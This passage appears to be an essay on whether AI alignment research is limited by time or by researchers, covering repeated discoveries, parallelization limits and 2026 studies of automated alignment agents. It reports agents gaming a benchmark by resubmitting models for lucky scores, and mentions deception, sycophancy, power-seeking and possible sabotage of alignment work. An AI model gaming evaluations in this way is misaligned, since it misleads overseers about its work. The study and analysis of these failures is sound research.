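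This is a problem for the serial view. A step that only one person is close to taking could be slow because the thinking can't be hurried, or because hardly anyone else is trying. Soares's argument requires the first explanation, whereas the second would be a reason to add researchers.

### Theory and engineering

Readers of Soares's argument pointed out that all his historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, where work may be unusually hard to divide among researchers. Engineers have often worked much faster in wartime, when governments gave them more money and colleagues. A defender replied that the examples came from those fields for a reason, since researchers don't yet know even in principle what aligning a very capable AI would involve, and engineers can divide the work only after somebody has found out.

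The wartime record fits this reply fairly well. Physicists had explained nuclear fission before the United States hired tens of thousands of people to build a bomb. But this order of events doesn't show that the theory developed slowly because it needed time rather than more people.

*How hard a problem is alignment*, an essay from 2026, compares how much work different problems have required. It builds on a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from trivial problems through steam engines, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to impossible ones. P versus NP is the question of whether computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The estimates below came largely from AI models and are very rough. The last column divides the person-years by the length of the period.

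| Problem | Period | Estimated person-years | Average number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | About 200 years | 15,000–30,000 | 75–150 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 69 years | 3.3–3.7 million | About 48,000–54,000 |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 55 years | 3,000–6,000 | 55–110 |
| AI alignment and safety, unfinished | 25 years | 3,600–27,000 | 140–1,100 |

Effort was spread unevenly over time, which the averages don't show. Early rocket theorists and experimenters put in only about 250–350 person-years between 1903 and 1945, or six to eight people at a time. Apollo and its immediate forerunners then used more than three million in 15 years. A defender of the serial view could say that rocketry needed four decades of thought before anyone could spend money on it usefully, while an opponent could say that it took that long because so few people were working on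 it.

The essay's author doubts that alignment resembles P versus NP. For the comparison to hold, most current work would have to be useless for controlling superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and the solution would have to depend on an abstract advance that very few people can work on. Safety in aviation and nuclear power has come mostly from adding precautions and fixing faults one by one, which many people can do together. But the author concedes that nobody could have made aircraft safe without understanding aerodynamics, and that alignment may also need a science that is still missing. The author estimates that alignment is 10–20% complete and recommends more than doubling the field's growth rate, as well as gaining time if possible.

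### Deciding which work is serial

To act on Soares's advice, funders have to know which pieces of research are serial before anyone has finished them. One reader objected that this assumes someone can allocate researchers almost perfectly. Divisible work may show which theoretical questions matter, so neglecting it could send theorists in the wrong direction for years.

The classification is uncertain even for established areas. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a neural network, can examine many parts of a network at once. But somebody first had to find a workable way to examine modern language models, and later methods built on that. The same field can include both foundational work that takes a long time and work that hundreds of people can share.

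Yudkowsky's warning about supposedly necessary steps also applies to his own side. He said he could list many requirements for a Moon landing that would sound convincing beforehand, some of which turned out to be unnecessary. Similarly, the discovery of Neptune looked like a chain of five steps, but a larger search could have replaced three of them. A list of the theoretical advances that alignment seems to require may also include unnecessary ones.

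Some alignment work may also have prerequisites in AI development. Researchers couldn't study how large language models deceive people before those models existed. One reader discussing Soares's argument pointed out that the features inside a small early image-recognition network are hard to interpret, whereas those in a deeper network trained on more varied images mostly make sense. If the next step in alignment requires a more capable model, years spent waiting for that model contribute little to the step. Soares answers that there will be too little time once the model exists, but this is a stronger argument for slowing down at that point than for slowing down now.

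### Whether the field is short of people

If the 25 years were one researcher's average search time and not a minimum, ten people searching independently would need only two and a half years on average. Soares clearly means a minimum, but his historical cases can't establish one, because they show only how long each discovery took with the people who happened to be working on it.

More attempts can also help when nobody can shorten the work. One reader suggested funding a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, on the assumption that about 1% would succeed. At that rate, a hundred independent teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Each team might still need ten years, but if the field funded only one team, it would probably have nothing after that time.

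Promising teams are hard to form. The same reader estimated from experience in academia that the chance of two competent researchers working well together on a new problem is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. That is one person's guess, but it is another reason why hiring ten people may achieve nothing while hiring a thousand might achieve something.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that the field is short of people, with far fewer working on the problem than outsiders assumed. A 2013 reply to Yudkowsky similarly argued that semiconductor research had so much money that it had probably used up most of the gains from hiring, whereas friendly AI research had not. The comparison is still useful because a small field can have both slow serial work and a severe shortage of researchers.

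It may also be possible to speed up individual researchers. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* accepts Yudkowsky's other assumptions but argues that growth should help serial research, because people in a richer economy get more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people, each starting from ignorance. If better tools and paid help gave a researcher nine hours of research a day instead of eight, a piece of work that needed 25 years would take a little over 22. This works only if progress depends on hours of work, and the essay allows that growth might not speed up thinking itself. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related point that automation could produce researchers who are more intelligent as well as more numerous.

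### Counterfactual impact and the study of singletons

Soares's argument concerns the whole field, but each researcher also has to decide what to work on. In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth advised people who want a large counterfactual impact, meaning a large difference from what would have happened without them, to study singletons. He wrote that multiples are useful for learning which parts of history were predictable, but that a discoverer probably made little difference if someone else was about to make the same discovery.

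Wentworth's tentative examples were Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of information, special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's germ theory of disease. He thought that in each case the closest earlier work was decades old and nobody else was near the key idea. Special relativity is a doubtful example. Wentworth recalled that Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had the mathematics 20 years before Einstein, but Lorentz published it in nearly final form only in 1904, a year before Einstein's paper. Einstein later said that the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905.

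Readers who replied to Wentworth found it hard to prove that any discovery had been far ahead of its time. If scientists accepted it quickly, their field may have been ready for it, with rivals close behind. If they ignored it for decades, as they did Mendel's, the discoverer had little effect on anyone in that time. Better evidence comes from discoverers who kept an important method secret. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw microorganisms through his own lenses but did not reveal how he made the lenses, and according to one reply, other lens makers took decades to catch up. Microbiology probably began earlier because of him, although few people may have been competing with him.

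Studying singletons also has a selection problem. Histories of science describe many people who worked alone on a neglected idea and were right, but very few who did the same and were wrong. Young researchers who imitate the famous cases will therefore tend to overestimate their odds of being right.

On the serial view, a discovery that others would soon make can still be well worth working on, provided that it is holding up later ones. Another reader asked Wentworth to suppose that science makes one important discovery a year and that these have to come in order. In that case, someone who makes next year's discovery this year brings every later one forward by a year too.

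### "Someone else will find it"

People who work on AI capabilities sometimes defend themselves with the opposite argument, that somebody else would make any discovery they didn't, so their work hardly changes when AGI arrives. One reader of Soares's argument thought that OpenAI leaving the race would have a small but real effect, and that a bright PhD student leaving would have about zero. The reader added that anyone who found something truly worrying could decide not to publish it.

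The defence is strongest in a crowded field. In the earlier example of ten steps with no minimum step time, 200 equally able people take six months per step. If one of them leaves, each step takes less than a day longer, and the goal is delayed by about nine days. In a field of 20, each step takes five years, and one departure would delay the goal by more than two and a half years.

By these numbers, the capabilities researcher has some excuse for staying but a better reason to change fields. If capabilities research is crowded and alignment research is not, one person's move would slow capabilities research by days and could speed up alignment research by months or years. The excuse also weakens as more people use it, because if 20 of the 200 left, the chain would take almost seven months longer.

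Soares accepts part of the defence. He writes that mainstream research is less likely to have a large counterfactual impact, because someone else will probably have the same idea within a few months or years. He thinks stranger research is less likely to bring AGI closer, but could bring it much closer if it did. He therefore wants both kinds of researcher to be careful about publishing. A few months also matter more to him than to most people, because he thinks alignment may narrowly miss its deadline.

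A researcher who discounts a paper's harm because a rival would have written it should also discount its benefit to alignment, unless there is reason to think fewer people could have supplied the benefit.

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, uses the argument about replacements to encourage safety researchers to leave AI companies. In an interview with Reed (2026), he said that many of them should move to governments because companies already employ a lot of safety researchers and would partly "pick up the slack". Like the capabilities researcher's excuse, his advice depends on how many people follow it, and he said it would probably be bad if all the safety researchers left at once.

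### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Soares still argue that alignment is far from solved. According to the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), direct attempts usually require a much deeper understanding of intelligence, on which scientists have made little progress in seventy years. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* quotes this passage and criticises the book for presenting progress in AI safety as slow, attributing this partly to MIRI's particular way of thinking about the problem. Seventy years of slow progress would be strong evidence that the work is serial if many people had spent those years trying to understand intelligence. But most AI researchers were trying to build systems that worked, whether or not they understood them.

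Irving shares the concern about time but not Soares's view of theory. He told Reed that superintelligence could arrive within two or three years, though it might take 10 to 20, and he wants governments to slow AI development now. But he thinks theory may be unusually easy to automate, because AI models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and check proofs. If he is right, the work that Soares considers most serial could be among the first to speed up. But the long pieces of work Soares describes consist mainly of finding the right concepts, and deciding what to prove is different from checking a proof.

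Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. Such a system might lack research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, but it could try many ideas and keep the interesting results. He adds that decisions that depend on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time.

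Even if those decisions take only 5% of a project and machines do everything else instantly, the project goes at most 20 times faster. That would turn 25 years into 15 months, a large gain if the 5% holds for the hardest problems. It may hold for today's experiments but not for a theorist whose whole job is to find a better concept. Leike himself reports little progress on tasks that are hard to judge, and concedes that there might not be much time to align superintelligence once AI begins to improve itself quickly.

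*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect* (David Africa, 2026) gives judgement much more weight. Africa argues that the main bottleneck is turning vague worries into precise questions and choosing which ones matter, and that AI is unlikely to replace human judgement on this within 18 months. He recommends that funders stop paying for more people to carry out experiments, because senior researchers with good judgement are becoming more valuable. By his account, the field is short of these researchers, and they take years to train.

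Results so far fit the distinction between measurable work and judgement. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on ten known problems that have public benchmarks or automated tests, but cautions that the success may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Checking results may be another slow step. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that alignment researchers can't safely rely on this, because a developer who wrongly believes an AI is safe may release it before anyone finds the error. If extra researchers produce more results, there will also be more to check. Extra years help only if people use them to find the mistakes, and some mistakes may not show up until an AI is more capable than its supervisors.

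The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes forecasts that capable AI will do most alignment work in a critical period of 6–12 months. It argues that the main constraint is institutional capacity, not intelligence. This gives the serial view a different basis, because organisations can take years to build even if the scientific problems turn out to be easy. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* raises a related worry that AI might become useful across the sciences only after its own rapid improvement has used up much of the time that alignment needed.

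Many people in the dispute want both more time and more effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. He describes the risk as "very elastic to how much people try". His estimate covers both measures, so a government can't use it to decide which to fund first.

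Supporters of a pause in AI development usually admit that it can't last indefinitely. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* concludes that, unless they expect a very long pause, they must be assuming that alignment research will speed up. A one-year pause gives a field of 100 people 100 more person-years and a field of 1,000 people 1,000 more, but either field gets only one more year for work that can't be divided among people.

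## Repeated discoveries in AI research, and automated researchers

The argument from repeated discovery ends with a claim about alignment research, and the field's own history is the obvious place to test it. That history is short but well documented. AI researchers usually post results online as soon as they have written them up, cite the work they built on, and thank the people who commented on drafts, so it is much easier to find out who knew what than with Newton and Leibniz.

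### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers need to know what each part of a language model responds to. Neurons, units whose activity is a single number, are the obvious parts to examine, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

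In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic suggested a reason. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own combination of neurons, which they called superposition. With two neurons, for example, three concepts can have directions 120° apart. When one concept is active at full strength, a measurement along either of the other directions gives −0.5, and a network that replaces negative numbers with zero correctly treats those concepts as absent. If all three are active at full strength, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are active at once.

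A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train to separate the concepts again. It converts a layer's activity, a list of numbers $\mathbf{x}$, into a usually longer list $\mathbf{c}$, then rebuilds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ from that list:

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{c}$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of learned constants, and each row of $M$ is the direction of one candidate concept, known as a feature. Training adjusts $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise

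$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total activity in $\mathbf{c}$, which pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each $\mathbf{x}$ from only a few features.

In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied this method to two small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published their version about three weeks later. Cunningham's team worked mainly on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a model reads and adds to. Bricken's team studied the 512 neurons of a one-layer model and extracted up to 131,072 features from them. Both teams found features, such as one that responds only to apostrophes, that were much easier to interpret than neurons. Later researchers could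 have built on either paper, so the two results are similar enough to count as the same discovery.

The teams were not isolated from each other. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had already published an interim report on sparse autoencoders, and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, who included Sharkey, builds on it. Bricken and colleagues describe their approach as similar to Sharkey's and credit his group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still trying several methods. Cunningham and colleagues also thank Adam Jermyn, a core contributor to the Anthropic paper, for comments on earlier versions of theirs. The two papers are good evidence that two teams could carry out the work at about the same time, but not that each had the idea without help.

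They also shared a reason to try it, because *Toy Models* had listed dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, as one of three ways to deal with superposition. It is harder to argue that *Toy Models* was a prerequisite. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, trace sparse, interpretable representations of sentences back to 2018, and Zeyu Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a language model in 2021. The components were already available, and *Toy Models* gave people a reason to combine them. This fits Merton's condition about the number of investigators better than it fits a chain in which each result depends on the one before.

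Researchers have since divided the work among many teams. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies, which cover new kinds of autoencoder and applications from translation to document search. But nobody has settled whether the features correspond to anything the original model uses. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues looked for a simple measure of whether the method was working and found nothing satisfactory. Lamsiyah and colleagues report experiments in which some common interpretability scores were about as high for randomised networks as for trained ones. In one test of steering a model towards a chosen language, a simpler method scored 84.5 and a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

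Soares would expect what happened here, with many people working in parallel while a conceptual problem stayed open. But three years without an answer is weak evidence that the problem needs time more than people. The problem could also have stayed open because a new variant of the method is easier to publish than a better test of it.

### R1 and Kimi k1.5

A more striking coincidence in AI capabilities research occurred on 20 January 2025, when two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, presented reasoning models called R1 and Kimi k1.5. Such models write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Both companies trained their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

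DeepSeek had the model attempt each problem several times and compared each attempt with the rest of the group. If attempt $i$ earns a reward of $r_i$, its adjusted score is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Moonshot's formula was different but also compared each reward with the group average. Neither company relied on searching through a tree of possible steps or on a separate model to grade each step, although many outsiders had expected reasoning models to need one or the other.

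OpenAI had released an early version of its reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. In the announcement, OpenAI disclosed that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use a long chain of thought, and that accuracy kept rising with more training and more time to think. In their papers, DeepSeek credits the o1 models as the first to improve reasoning by lengthening the chain of thought, and Moonshot compares k1.5 with o1. Neither company can therefore claim to have had the decisive idea independently of OpenAI.

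OpenAI did not publish its training method, so DeepSeek and Moonshot may still have worked out the details independently of each other. If so, their simple recipe is a limited kind of multiple discovery, since both teams had the same hint. Even this is uncertain, because DeepSeek had published its formula in early 2024 and both companies had shown preview models in November. The matching announcement dates don't show when either team had the idea.

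The speed of the response supports Soares's view that rivals close to the frontier catch up quickly. OpenAI's rivals learned from its announcement that the approach worked, so they avoided spending months on approaches that didn't.

DeepSeek's reported failures also provide some evidence about prerequisites. In a later version of the paper, published in *Nature*, its researchers wrote that early attempts at similar training on smaller models had brought no meaningful improvement on competition mathematics. A strong enough starting model therefore looks like a prerequisite, but it did not have to be large. Within weeks of R1's release, other teams got good results from small models that had already been trained on a lot of mathematics.

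### Logical induction

Some people who answered Wentworth's request for singletons named discoveries close to alignment, including logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory handles these badly because it assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of what they know. But a sensible person who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π would give each digit a probability of about 10%.

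Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. Each day the algorithm takes a growing list of simple trading strategies, each with a limited budget, and searches for prices at which their combined trades could make at most a negligible profit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. In the long run, no efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

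The person who nominated logical induction had expected it to be impossible, because a statement can refer to its own price, as in "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents". If the price is low, the statement is true and the price should be high, but a high price makes it false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided this problem by considering only strategies whose trades change smoothly as prices change. Over time, the price of such a statement settles very close to 50 cents.

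The same person judged that nobody else had been close, though others had worked on related problems. The philosopher Haim Gaifman wrote about probabilities for arithmetical statements in 2004, and Marcus Hutter and colleagues constructed probabilities for logical sentences in 2013. The main mathematical ingredients were much older. Fixed-point theorems date from the 1910s, and the theory of computation and Bruno de Finetti's account of probability as betting date from the 1930s. If these were the only prerequisites, logical induction could have been discovered 80 years earlier.

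The search for a theory of how a machine should reason about mathematical questions it hasn't finished working out seems to have been long and to have involved very few people. MIRI was one of the few organisations that wanted such a theory, and it published several partial results before it found an answer. With more people searching, the answer might have come sooner. A second independent discovery is unlikely now, because anyone interested can read the published one.

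Another suggestion was Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study models, including neural networks, in which many settings produce the same predictions. Watanabe developed it before deep learning became popular, when few people had a reason to look for such a theory, so this example is ambiguous in the same way as logical induction.

### The missing repeat rate

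We can't tell from these cases how often alignment discoveries are repeated. People remember them because they were surprising or influential, and two of the four concern theory from a small community. Even if a random sample of four discoveries included two repeated ones, the 95% confidence interval for the repeat rate would run from about 7% to 93%.

It would take fairly little work to properly estimate how often alignment researchers make the same discovery independently. A researcher could draw 300 alignment papers at random, check them for the notes on concurrent work that AI papers often include, search for overlaps that the papers don't mention, and ask the teams what they knew of each other. If the true rate were 10%, the estimate would usually fall within about 3.4 percentage points of it. This would help show how crowded the field is, but not how many steps it has left.

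For now, the cases offer modest support for the role of attention. Several people arrived at similar results after a prominent publication suggested the direction, and the candidate singletons came from areas where few people were looking. None of the cases shows a long chain in which each step depended on the one before.

### Trammell's ceiling

Many future researchers in the field may be AI systems, which could increase in number far faster than people. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard growth models overstate what such an increase would achieve. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods, but two research teams that do the same work produce little more than one team would, because a second copy of a design is almost worthless.

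In conventional models such as Jones's, nothing limits how fast progress can be. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to double its productivity. However many of today's engineers join the project, they won't do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. He therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods that let people or machines divide up research and combine the results. In simplified form,

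$$E = \min(R, P)$$

where $E$ is the amount of useful research effort, $R$ is the amount available and $P$ is the amount that current tools can put to use. Suppose that tools can coordinate 10,000 AI researchers and a company has a million. Another million would add nothing, whereas tools that could coordinate 20,000 would double the useful effort.

Trammell describes three ways this could affect a feedback loop in which AI improves AI:

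- If $P$ grows at least as fast as research effort, the loop runs as the conventional models predict.
- If $P$ grows faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, progress still explodes, but later.
- If $P$ grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

The time experiments take is part of what limits how much automated researchers can speed up AI research. Training a model is a long sequence of calculations, many of which depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten each one. Running every possible experiment at once is impossible. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be $2^{10{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ versions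 to try.

The rest comes from coordination, which Trammell expects to be easier for AI systems than for people. New copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and records immediately. But copies of one model share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones by training copies differently.

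Trammell doesn't estimate the ceiling, and he thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than this ceiling has. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents start to repeat each other's work.

### Whether copies repeat each other

Nobody seems to have run Trammell's test on a large scale, but several experiments from 2026 used small groups of agents. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks. The average best score rose by 21% on a programming-contest problem, but the extra agents brought no gain on a task close to the one Trammell suggests, improving the training of a small language model. The groups also slowed down, with the best score on the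 contest problem rising by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget.

*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a small-scale multiple in a run where four agents worked on a program that reads structured text files. The agents shared notes and a record of attempts. About 2.8 hours in, two of them submitted the same change within two minutes of each other, and the two versions received the same score. The logs record that each agent chose the change before it could see the other's attempt, so this overlap is better documented than most in the history of science. Its cause is less clear, because the agents used the same model and had read the same notes. One agent later claimed a direction so that the others would avoid it, but another duplicated the work anyway.

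In *TIDE* (2026), parallel agents looked for problems in collections of files without any contact, so sharing notes can't explain why they tended to find the same conspicuous ones, usually only a couple of distinct problems in each case. Telling later agents to look for less obvious problems helped in one setting, but they still found fewer than a single agent did. Telling an agent what others had already found worked better. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a similar result, called the "Artificial Hivemind", in which ideas generated by language models clustered in narrow regions. In the earlier example of ten schools whose members all tried the same thing, the parallel agents would belong to one school.

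By contrast, *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) reports that independent runs on the same task often stopped improving at very different scores, so copies of one model don't always reach similar results. The researchers then split an agent into several branches, each with the accumulated files but no memory of the conversation, and continued from whichever branch scored highest. Across thirteen tasks, this method beat a single continuous run that used the same amount of computing.

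Copies are therefore worth having, but how people organise them matters a great deal. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents tried to make programs for graphics chips run faster. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles produced programs with 1.9–27.5% less delay than agents working separately, and 1.3–33.9% less than agents that shared without having roles. These ranges imply that sharing without roles was sometimes harmful, because in the comparison with the 33.9% difference, the agents working separately must have beaten those that only shared by at least 8%. Rapid communication can lead all the agents to try the same approach, as it can with human researchers.

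### Specified problems and open questions

AI agents have done useful alignment research on problems with a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to reduce in smaller models, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a training method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes, and shared the result with the other agents.

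For each test, they measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the improvements across several tests, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so they couldn't succeed by improving only one test score. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The top method for each of the ten problems improved the model on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

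Chen's team also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers chose, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The result is good evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a person, but not that they have better ideas.

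The agents didn't search very widely. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% used the same general kind of training. Removing the shared forum lowered the sycophancy score from 23.3% to 17.1%, which suggests that sharing results helped, but this comparison is based on single runs. In two extra experiments, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model rated as new. The winning methods were more original than the human ideas, but in a broader test of behaviour, one did better than the usual method and the other worse. Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

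Results have been much worse on open questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, again based on Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 to run the model. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

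The agents had no access to the unpublished papers, but their first hypotheses resembled the original teams' early approaches. This modest repeated discovery suggests that the existing literature made those ideas easy to reach. The agents then rejected these hypotheses after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and never changed direction again, though it had 110 hours left. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a second test of one question.

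Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had produced the work and may have preferred their own methods. Some members of the team also disclosed that they were already sceptical of rapid self-improvement by AI. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better. The design is also useful for studying Merton's thesis, which lacks a test with a deadline. Giving someone the question from an unpublished discovery and a fixed amount of time to answer it comes close to such a test. It can't test the whole thesis, because whoever sets the test has already chosen the question.

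More copies would help less with open questions than with scored ones, because without a score somebody has to recognise the best answer. The method in *Fork-and-Flush* relies on a score to choose between branches. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an AI reviewer that rejected every draft, but both final papers were bad, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

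Copies that share blind spots are also poor checks on each other. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it in only 0.8% of cases, but if they always miss the same errors, the figure stays at 20%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated alignment research will contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI deliberately sabotages the work.

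### More researchers and faster researchers

AI could speed up research by adding researchers, which shortens only the search for each step, or by making each researcher faster, which can also shorten the minimum step time. The earlier example of ten steps, with 20 researchers and a four-year minimum, shows how much this difference matters. The last row assumes that three of the four years are spent on experiments that nobody can speed up.

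| Change | Minimum step time | Average search per step | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 5 years | 90 years |
| Ten times as many, all independent | 4 years | 6 months | 45 years |
| Ten times as many, but the extra ones only repeat the others | 4 years | 5 years | 90 years |
| Ten times as fast at everything | About 5 months | 6 months | 9 years |
| Ten times as fast, except for experiments | 3.1 years | 6 months | 36 years |

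The example overstates the benefit of faster researchers, because some of the search would also consist of experiments. Still, it shows why the number of AI researchers is a poor predictor of how soon they will finish.

The difference affects alignment. Chen and colleagues could test about 150 methods for each problem because training took only half an hour. They expect more serious failures to appear only after an AI has been working for days, and fear that these will be slower to solve than capabilities problems, where feedback is easier to get. Five agents testing 150 methods complete about 30 rounds each. If each round took three days, 30 rounds would take 90 days, and adding agents would increase the number of methods tested per round but not shorten the rounds. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers could skip many of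 the slow ones.
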